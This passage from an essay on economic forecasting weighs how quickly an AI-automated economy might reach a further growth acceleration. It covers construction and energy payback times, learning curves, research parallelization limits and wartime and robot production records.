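Suppose the economy would double every month if new machines entered service immediately. If each machine instead takes three months to enter service, the economy doubles about every ten weeks. Making the machines ten times as productive then shortens the doubling time only to about four weeks, compared with three days without the delay.

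Construction time is a serious difficulty for a second transition. Better machines alone can't raise growth a hundredfold if factories still take months to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could build most structures in three to six months. The effective delay is about half that, because some materials arrive near the end. Even so, delays this long would rule out doubling every few days unless construction changed completely.

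### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy would be the next obstacle. A fast-growing economy would soon use up cheap oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate. If the economy ran on today's solar panels, the power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to reproduce itself. The whole economy could then double no faster than about every 17 months.

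In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how much faster solar power could reproduce if engineers designed it only for that purpose. Most of the material in an ordinary panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years, but his panel would last one year. It would be a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which a machine would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film would contain two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

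This system would produce the energy needed to make another like it in 10.4 days. Somebody also has to supply energy to build the factories that make the parts, and that cost rises with growth. In a fast-growing economy the average factory is young and has made few panels, so each panel accounts for a larger share of the energy that went into the factory. With g as the growth rate per day, Binder's formula for the payback time in days is

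payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

The figure of 154 comes from adding up the manufacturing steps. Smelting aluminium, for example, accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days, and a smelter takes 16 days to use as much energy as went into building it. Multiplying these two numbers gives 46 of the 154.

The daily growth rate, g, can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so its maximum is the solution to 154g² + 10.4g = 1. That is 5.4 percent a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. For the four designs Binder considers, with and without batteries and long cables, the shortest doubling times range from about ten days to a month, even if every step in the supply chain includes 12 days of transport.

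Some of the technology is unproven. Nobody yet makes such panels at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder also used an AI model, Claude, to help develop the design and estimate the factories. However, the energy required is spread across many parts, so an error in one of them would not change the result much.

The larger uncertainty is about everything other than energy. Even if energy were free, today's production methods would take five or six months to double the economy, instead of seven, because machine tools and steel would become the limit. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with his solar power system. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. His calculation therefore removes one major objection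 to the economy doubling in weeks, but doubling that fast would require similar redesigns in most other industries.

### Learning by making more

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because products get cheaper as people make more of them, a relation economists call a learning curve. If robots and other machines become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

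The speed of acceleration depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates from several studies:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other, mostly electrical, industries | 2 to 5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
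| Farming | 2 to 10 |

Their range of one to five doublings comes from these figures. The estimate for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. The figures for chips, farming and the whole economy measure experience by total research spending instead of by units produced, so they apply only if research grows in step with production.

Call the number of doublings k, and suppose the economy doubles in a year at first. The doubling time then halves after every k doublings. After six halvings, it is 1/64 of a year, or just under six days. The total time to get there is

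k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) = about 2k years

If the economy instead starts with a doubling time of six months, in the middle of Binder's range for redesigned factories, its doubling time has to halve only five times, which takes about half as long.

| Doublings that halve the cost (k) | Fall in cost per doubling | Wait for doubling in under a week, starting from one year | Growth in output by then | Wait starting from six months |
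|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 64-fold | 1 year |
| 3 | 21% | 6 years | about 260,000-fold | 3 years |
| 5 | 13% | 10 years | about a billionfold | 5 years |

If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the waits would be a little under 30 percent shorter. Hanson's "year or two" is therefore possible on a learning curve, but only if machines learn about as fast as the most favourable estimates. With the average for the whole economy, the wait is three to six years. (Starting from monthly doubling, it would be about two months if k is 1 and nine months if k is 5.)

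The growth in output matters as much as the time. A 64-fold increase is easy to imagine, but the economy would probably hit physical limits before it grew a billion-fold, so if learning is slow, the second transition might never come.

Humanoid robots could well have a steep learning curve, because companies have made fewer than 100,000 of them and cumulative production would double quickly at first. But cheaper robots would hardly speed up the economy. In Binder's model, making robots and computing free raises growth by only about 8 percent when plants run day and night. For growth to double, buildings, machinery, metals and power equipment must all become cheaper, and industry has already made so much of these that cumulative production would double more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

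Binder's figures in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* show that the fastest rate at which the US economy could grow with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Industry gained a great deal of experience in those seventy years, but it used much of it to replace workers with machines, which lowered costs but raised the capital needed for each unit of output. A learning curve based on past prices may therefore mostly measure savings in labour, which would be nearly worthless once labour was almost free.

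The trend could reverse after automation, since economizing on capital would then be the main way to grow faster. Engineers have had little reason to do this so far, so many easy improvements might remain. A commenter on the Forethought note argued that very intelligent AI should learn more from each doubling than people do. But if a doubling takes a week, there is only a week to find out what went wrong with the last design.

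Davidson and Hadshar also check whether learning could go far enough before the Earth ran out of room for robots. They estimate that solar energy could support about a billion times as many humanoids as companies have made so far. If k is 5, that growth would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days. If k is 3, the doubling time would fall to a few hours. If k is 1, it would fall to less than a second, which is absurd, so no such curve can continue forever.

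But the calculation starts from today's tiny number of robots. By the time machines do nearly all the work, there might already be a billion robots. The remaining growth would then be only about 100,000-fold, enough to reach a doubling time of eight days if k is 3, or five weeks if k is 5.

### Flies, rats and small machines

Living things already reproduce much faster than factories. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rat populations double in about six weeks in good conditions. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer examples with brains, because machines that rebuild an economy must do complicated things. They accept that even flies may be too simple and weak, and that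 nobody can program a fly.

They base their eventual doubling time of days or weeks on these examples, and they call it an upper bound on speed. Several readers objected that animals did not evolve to be the fastest possible factories, so they show that such speeds are possible but don't rule out faster ones.

Another commenter made the opposite objection, that animals have an unfair advantage. A fly's food contains complex molecules that other organisms have already made, as if a robot could find finished motors lying on the ground. The commenter estimated that animal growth takes roughly 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making industrial equipment takes about 100. Machines could also feed on plants and animals, but they would eventually run out and have to go back to smelting rock.

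Davidson replied that plants make their own food and still grow quickly. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in about 1.3 to 4.5 days. But it takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, whereas a mine has to crush many tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Duckweed also has almost no stem or roots to maintain. Binder has a similar doubt about algae, the fastest of which double every couple of hours. Algae can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

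Smaller machines have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material and lose heat faster. Much of this advantage disappears when the machines pile up, because those in the middle can lose heat only through the ones around them. A tiny machine that copies itself also has to carry a whole factory inside it, most of which is idle at any moment. All its parts must survive the same conditions, so it can't contain anything like a steel furnace. Some jobs also require size; a radiation shield, for instance, has to be centimetres thick.

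A factory of ordinary machines might reproduce itself faster if the machines were smaller, even if they weren't microscopic. A commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop could reproduce itself in about a year, or in five weeks if it ran day and night, used shorter-lived equipment and was five times smaller. The smaller size helped most, since many machines work about five times faster at that scale. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way. A miniature economy would also make miniature goods, but it could grow quickly at that size and use a small part of its capacity to build full-sized machines. The commenter's analysis is much cruder than Binder's, so the five-week estimate is better evidence that size is worth studying than that such a shop would work.

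Binder leaves advanced nanotechnology out of his main calculation in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but he doubts that it would escape the limits he found. If it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, its batteries and cables would take about as much energy to make as conventional ones, and energy production would still take weeks to double. If it used power where it collected it, the main limit would be the thickness of the solar panels, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

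## How quickly automated research could deliver the next technology

Redesigned factories might let an automated economy double every four to eight months, and Binder doubts that existing methods could do much better. A second transition within a year or two would therefore probably require an invention that the first did not produce. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, makes the boldest prediction about how soon that invention would come. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology radically faster than people could, and writes that after "a year or two" they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. JS Denain and Anson Ho quote her in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026).

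Interstellar spacecraft would add little to economic growth within a year or two, since the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. Molecular nanotechnology might speed up growth a great deal in that time if very small machines could copy themselves in days.

Cotra's year or two begins when superhuman AI takes over research, which is earlier than Hanson's starting point, when machines already do nearly all the work. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outdo every human expert at computer-based tasks in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, such AI might control enough robots to make more chips and robots without human help. If she is right, nanotechnology would be ready while robots were still taking over the physical economy. The second transition would then follow the first with almost no gap, or merge with it.

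### Cotra's reasons

In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach "parity" within a few years, meaning that an AI company would lose more progress by removing its AI than by removing its staff. The company would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks this would speed up progress so much that, within another year, human researchers would only get in the way.

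The resulting AI could probably learn new skills from far less data than today's models need, including the skills to operate robots, mines and chip factories. After that, Cotra thinks, automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She and the journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar argument earlier in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, where they estimated that a lab whose AI could replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

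These arguments mostly concern how soon AI would become superhuman, and much less how long superhuman AI would need to invent nanotechnology. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, Cotra argues that a growing population of AIs would keep running out of materials and energy sources, and would have to discover new science to replace them. She writes that "perhaps eventually" the AIs would run inside microscopic machines that copied themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, but she gives no date for this.

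In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss whether AI might skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory work on tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way to do without people, but says it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Cotra is more cautious here than her "year or two", saying it is hard to give the self-copying machines a very low probability.

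Lee also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

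Her first answer is a good one for the second transition, because machines that already did nearly all the work would have that knowledge. But it doesn't help with a new technology, which nobody has operated. Whoever builds the first nanotechnology factory will have to learn its peculiarities by running it.

A major invention may also leave the growth rate unchanged. Cotra and Piper point out in *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* that most new technologies don't speed up growth, and argue that advanced AI might be an exception because it could massively increase research effort. That increase would already have happened by the time of the second transition, so the next invention would have to speed up growth in some other way, such as by shortening the time machines take to reproduce.

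### A thousand years of thought in one year

AI researchers could be faster as well as more numerous. Hanson's ems, running at 1,000 times human speed, would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. He told MIT IDE that an em's useful career would last perhaps a subjective century, which at that speed is about five weeks, so ten generations of scientists could work one after another in a year.

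Thinking faster helps with problems that adding people can't solve, such as an argument in which each step depends on the one before. One person who thinks a thousand times faster will finish that argument a thousand times sooner, but a thousand people thinking at normal speed won't.

Experiments and construction don't speed up the way thinking does. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour laboratory test would feel like eleven months, a week of waiting for a sample to grow like nineteen years, and the 168 days Tesla spent building its Shanghai factory like 460 years.

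A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, gives the overall effect. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

In Duraisamy's example, AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, but the whole project goes only about 65 percent faster. The next table assumes that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, while experiments and construction take as long as they do now.

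| Share of the project spent waiting | Project that would take people 20 years | Project that would take people 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 11 weeks | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

The amount of thinking required hardly matters in the top two rows. Even a problem that would take human researchers a century could be solved in about a year, but only if the unavoidable waits, added end to end, total a year or less.

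Researchers could spend less time waiting for experiments by running them side by side, using faster equipment or choosing them more cleverly. They could also replace some experiments with computer simulations, but those can involve waiting too. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that some problems, including physical simulation, require long chains of calculations in which each depends on the one before. Faster chips speed up such a chain, but adding more chips doesn't help much.

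If each round of building and testing a machine takes a month, engineers can complete only 12 to 24 rounds in a year or two, however fast they think. Ord considers this minimum cycle time a neglected limit on intelligence explosions. A population of fast minds could test thousands of designs in each round, but they couldn't apply what they learned until the next one.

The effect therefore depends heavily on the field. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the largest speedups in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. They expect smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The economist Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), in which the speedup in any field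 depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Molecular nanotechnology probably falls somewhere between these groups. Researchers can calculate a lot about how a few thousand atoms behave, but a machine that copies itself has to work despite impurities, heat and worn parts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's overall forecast is slower than Cotra's. They estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort will grow at least 25-fold a year, because each year the computing available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of computing supports ten times as many AI researchers. That would multiply the effort by more than 600 in two years. But they expect only about a century of technological progress in something under ten years, or a bit more than ten times the usual speed.

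If research ran at ten times its usual speed, Cotra's year or two would bring 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress, which can be enough for some inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, at that speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Nanotechnology could arrive on Cotra's schedule only if it is no more than 20 years of ordinary research away, or if the speedup is much greater than tenfold.

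### Dividing the work among more researchers

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models leave out a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Doubling every factory, worker and machine should at least double production, because the second set can repeat what the first does, but doubling the number of researchers may achieve much less, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worthless.

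The usual models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling research effort may speed up progress by less than a factor of two. But they assume that every further doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, which implies that with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed.

Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, but somebody has to develop the simulator first. Trammell calls this kind of tool "parallelization technology". In his model,

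useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current tools can divide and recombine)

He thinks there may be no permanent limit. Better robots and software might make it possible to redesign and rebuild the whole factory very quickly. The result depends on how fast the tools improve compared with the number of researchers.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
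|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, just as standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

If the last case is true, automated research could contribute to the first transition without ever producing the smooth acceleration that growth models predict. A second transition would then have to come from one unusually powerful invention. If an explosion happens slowly, the second transition could still come from research in general, but later than the five months to eight years those models suggest.

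Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to organize them. That could change if the number of AI researchers grows extremely quickly.

AI research is also hard to divide into parallel work. Researchers can't try every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every version would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before choosing others. Each training run also contains steps that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any one of them.

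Trammell lists several ways in which AI might speed up research besides adding researchers:

- Each AI could become more intelligent and get better at choosing which ideas to pursue, much faster than people can.
- AI models presumably wouldn't leave a leading lab to start a competitor, which some growth models suggest would help technology considerably.
- Developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied in how they think than a human team of the same size.

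Today's models are far from having that variety, because copies of the same model share the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AI researchers would also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he adds that developers could build bigger minds instead of more of them, so less work would have to pass between separate researchers.

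A one-time jump in coordination wouldn't sustain an endless explosion, but a second transition needs only one more big speedup. A large enough jump might bring the necessary invention within reach before the limit started to matter. But if the jump came with the first AI researchers, it would happen before the first transition, and some of its benefits would already have gone into that transition.

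Nobody has measured how much duplicated work limits the gains from adding more AI researchers. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as finding ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see how many agents could work on the problem before they began to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which is a separate effect.

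AI agents may find it unusually easy to divide up a problem when a short training run shows whether a change has helped. But agents looking for an unknown invention would have no list of parts to assign and no quick way to check each one.

### How close AI is to doing the research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

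Cotra also expects it soon, but in her Planned Obsolescence post on parity she judged that AI agents could not yet do the research alone. She thought that if agents replaced all the researchers and engineers at AI companies, they would probably get badly stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, because agents could already run for a long time and leave instructions and notes for other agents.

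In her January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects, even though they beat human experts at one-off tasks. These weaknesses would matter even more in a large population, because a million agents that learned little from their failures could keep repeating one another's mistakes.

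Developing nanotechnology would be a long, open-ended project of this kind. Researchers would have to build each molecular machine they design to find out whether it works, and remember what went wrong if it fails.

AI's contribution to AI research may be close to the level at which progress keeps accelerating on its own. A very rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that Anthropic would meet the condition for this self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its researchers 15 percent more productive. Productivity here means research output, and raising it by 15 percent is harder than saving 15 percent of staff time because research also needs computing and other inputs.

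*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that experts disagree about whether progress would accelerate or level off. New data might not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

Even a model with a strong feedback loop allows more time than Cotra does. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Taken literally, this result means both transitions would have to happen in those six years, so the gap between them could still be as short as a year or two. But the simulation describes technology with only a few overall numbers, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular machine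 would be ready in time.

### Estimating how hard a technology is to build

Denain and Ho, whose essay doesn't necessarily reflect Epoch AI's views, divide Cotra's argument into two parts. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, but they are less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology. They say people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to develop.

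The Epoch AI essay proposes starting with a precise definition of one technology, such as a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them towards other stars. The analyst would then state assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. For example, the analyst could assume that each AI can replace any remote worker and needs one H100, a powerful chip for running AI. The last step is to estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

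Estimating how quickly automated research could deliver the next technology would build on exploratory engineering, in which people work out whether a future technology is physically possible and how someone might build it. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking apart planets. They concluded that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis that adds assumptions about AI labour, Binder's solar power design.

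Space rockets and communications satellites are two historical examples of successful exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while solid fuels such as gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached outer space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed a system of three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before such satellites were in use.

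Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples to make their point, and that a full record including the failures might look much worse. The examples also show how long a sound idea can take to become a machine. Tsiolkovsky's took 41 years and Clarke's took 19, so development would have to be about twenty and ten times faster, respectively, to fit into two years. People had other priorities for much of that time, so a determined effort could have been quicker even without AI.

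One way to answer the objection that nobody can predict what superintelligence would do is to start with the easier case of a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. If we could show that they would develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If we found that they probably couldn't, smarter AIs still might, but we would know which extra abilities they needed.

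An estimate for the second transition would also have to include the time it takes to get from the first working machine to a large industry. Suppose researchers make one gram of a material that can copy itself. Growing it to a billion tonnes takes about 50 doublings, which is seven weeks if it doubles every day and almost a year if it doubles every week. At the weekly rate, even an invention made on the first day after full automation would use up half or more of Hanson's year or two before it mattered much to the economy. Conventional factories could shorten this by making a larger starting stock, if they could make the material at all.

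### What Hanson thinks might follow ems

Hanson's candidates for the next technology are ways to think and communicate rather than new kinds of factory. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he bases them on pairs of inventions in calculating and communicating that appeared around the middle of past eras. The first known writing is about 5,000 years old and the first known mathematics textbooks about 4,000, while the farming era lasted 7,000 to 10,000 years. The telegraph and the idea of the computer both came early in the industrial era, but computers and digital communication spread widely only in the last several decades.

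The first candidate is a language for brain states, which ems could use to share thoughts more directly and to let additional hardware do part of their thinking. The second is something like a combinatorial prediction market, which ems could use to pool what they know about many subjects. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price indicates how likely each event is. In a combinatorial market, people can also bet on combinations of events, such as whether a new machine will work if a certain material turns out to be strong enough.

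Hanson calls this a "weak inference", and it is weaker still as a guide to timing. He can't date the origins of language and reasoning, and the industrial era hasn't ended, so the delay before the next era can be measured only for farming. Writing appeared nearly 5,000 years before industry took off, or about five doublings of the farming economy. If ems invented a comparable pair of innovations midway through a year or two of monthly doubling, five more doublings would take five months and fit in the time left, but one example is a poor basis for a forecast.

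Hanson's candidates fit Trammell's argument well, although he wrote the post for other reasons. A language for brain states and a market for pooling beliefs would both help a large population of researchers share results and avoid duplicating work. They are parallelization technologies, as are their predecessors. In the Epoch AI conversation, Trammell gives language, writing and the internet as examples of how people have become better at working together. If coordination is what limits automated research, inventions like Hanson's could raise the limit, which might explain why the effect on growth comes later.

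This also makes them doubtful candidates if ordinary AI arrives before ems. Copies of an AI model can already start from identical knowledge, and developers have strong reasons to improve how the copies exchange information long before robots do nearly all the work. By the end of the first transition, AI might already have something like Hanson's language for brain states. That language would then already be contributing to the automated economy's speed, so the next jump would need a different invention.

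## What production records and today's economy show

A new kind of machine can't speed up the economy until factories make it in large numbers. Nobody has seen an automated economy do this, but there are records of how quickly people have expanded production of robots, and of weapons and rubber in wartime. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses these records to estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work.

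They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They mostly set aside robots that build more robots, and they don't model superintelligent AI directing the work. Their results therefore apply to the run-up to the first transition, and can't show how fast an automated economy would double. The results are still a useful baseline for the second transition, because they give some idea of how long people take to replace old equipment with new, and so how much faster machines would have to be.

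### Robots made so far

The doubling times in this table are trends from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

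Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend in humanoid production, which would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 if it kept doubling every six months. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Today's humanoids can also do little useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing, and that demand doesn't show how many a warehouse would buy.

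They are more confident in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges.

Factories have used robotic arms for decades, longer than other kinds of robots, but production of the arms has grown the slowest and now takes eight years to double. The cause is probably a lack of demand, since a factory run by people needs only so many arms. The slow growth is therefore weak evidence against robot production accelerating as it grows. Growth in arms picked up again in the 2010s, when China expanded its manufacturing. In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, every new factory would need robots, so demand would grow as fast as the number of factories.

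### When demand suddenly rises

To see how fast production might grow if robots became much more useful, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where a war or other shock suddenly increased demand. The last column gives the doubling times implied by their growth factors.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
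| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | almost none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would cut the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for more established robots. The increase for drones was below the 1.4 to 2.2 range, even though Ukraine's wartime producers started in small workshops and output passed two million a year. The drone figure is a worldwide average, so it may hide much faster growth in Ukraine.

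None of these industries came close to doubling every month, even though the United States made more tanks and planes partly by converting car factories. An entire economy can't grow this way, because there is nothing outside it to convert. The wartime doubling times are therefore no evidence that an economy could double every six months.

Production records are better evidence about how quickly a new technology could replace an old one, since that involves moving resources from one industry to another. Synthetic rubber is the most useful case because the industry started from almost nothing. Even with enormous government funding and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build it. If an automated economy needed as long for the technology behind a second transition, the transition would come at least two years after Hanson's date, even if the invention were ready on the first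 day.

To build such an industry in a year, machines would have to work four times as fast as wartime America did. That doesn't seem extreme for robots that work day and night and need no training. But the planners of the rubber programme already knew what they wanted to make. A second transition within a year or two must also leave time for invention.

Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than anything in the table, so companies would spend more and work harder to remove obstacles. But a government at war can order whole industries to change what they make.

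### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai factory, which Binder counts as built in 168 days, took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Much of the work in opening a factory is installing and testing precision equipment, developing the production process and preparing the workers. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Tesla is an American company, so a lack of know-how can't be the main reason Western factories take longer.

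Western companies can save time by converting old plants. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from making petrol vehicles to electric ones in 8 to 10 months.

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building them would take around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. These numbers are small for a world economy, so the factories aren't slow to build because of a shortage of workers. Robots would speed up construction mainly by working longer hours and making fewer mistakes, and much less by adding to the workforce.

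If each new generation of factories took 6 to 9 months, a year or two would allow one to four generations. A technology that had to grow by using its own products to build the next factories would not expand much in that time, unless builders could put up thousands of factories at once.

Components are the other obstacle. Most are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40. Manufacturers make about three million a year of one important type, the planetary reducer, and a typical humanoid uses six. Current output could therefore supply only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would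 reach that limit in 2028.

More dexterous robots would reach it sooner. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied the design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Simpler hands would be enough for much warehouse work, and better software can sometimes make up for their limits.

This limit can rise, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a large enough rise in demand could increase supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Still, few people would have predicted that a type of gear would be the component to run short. A technology new enough to cause a second transition would probably need parts that nobody yet makes in quantity, and its builders might learn which part limited production only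 after they had started.

Denain and Rivière combine all this in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Reaching 5 to 10 million would mean doubling output every six and a half to eight months. If output kept doubling at that pace, the world would have its billionth humanoid around 2035. At the pace the paper calls clearly achievable, that would happen between 2037 and 2040. A billion robots, each doing the work of several people, could replace most manual labour, so these dates are a rough guide to when people alone could finish the first transition. Robots would help to build robots long before then, and the paper predicts that this would shorten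 the process after the first few waves of production. Forethought's estimate that robots could double about once a year is consistent with these faster rates, because a single product can draw on the rest of industry.

### Growth in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, output would double in about sixteen and a half years. This is fast for a rich country, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that growth reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.2 percent by the fourth.

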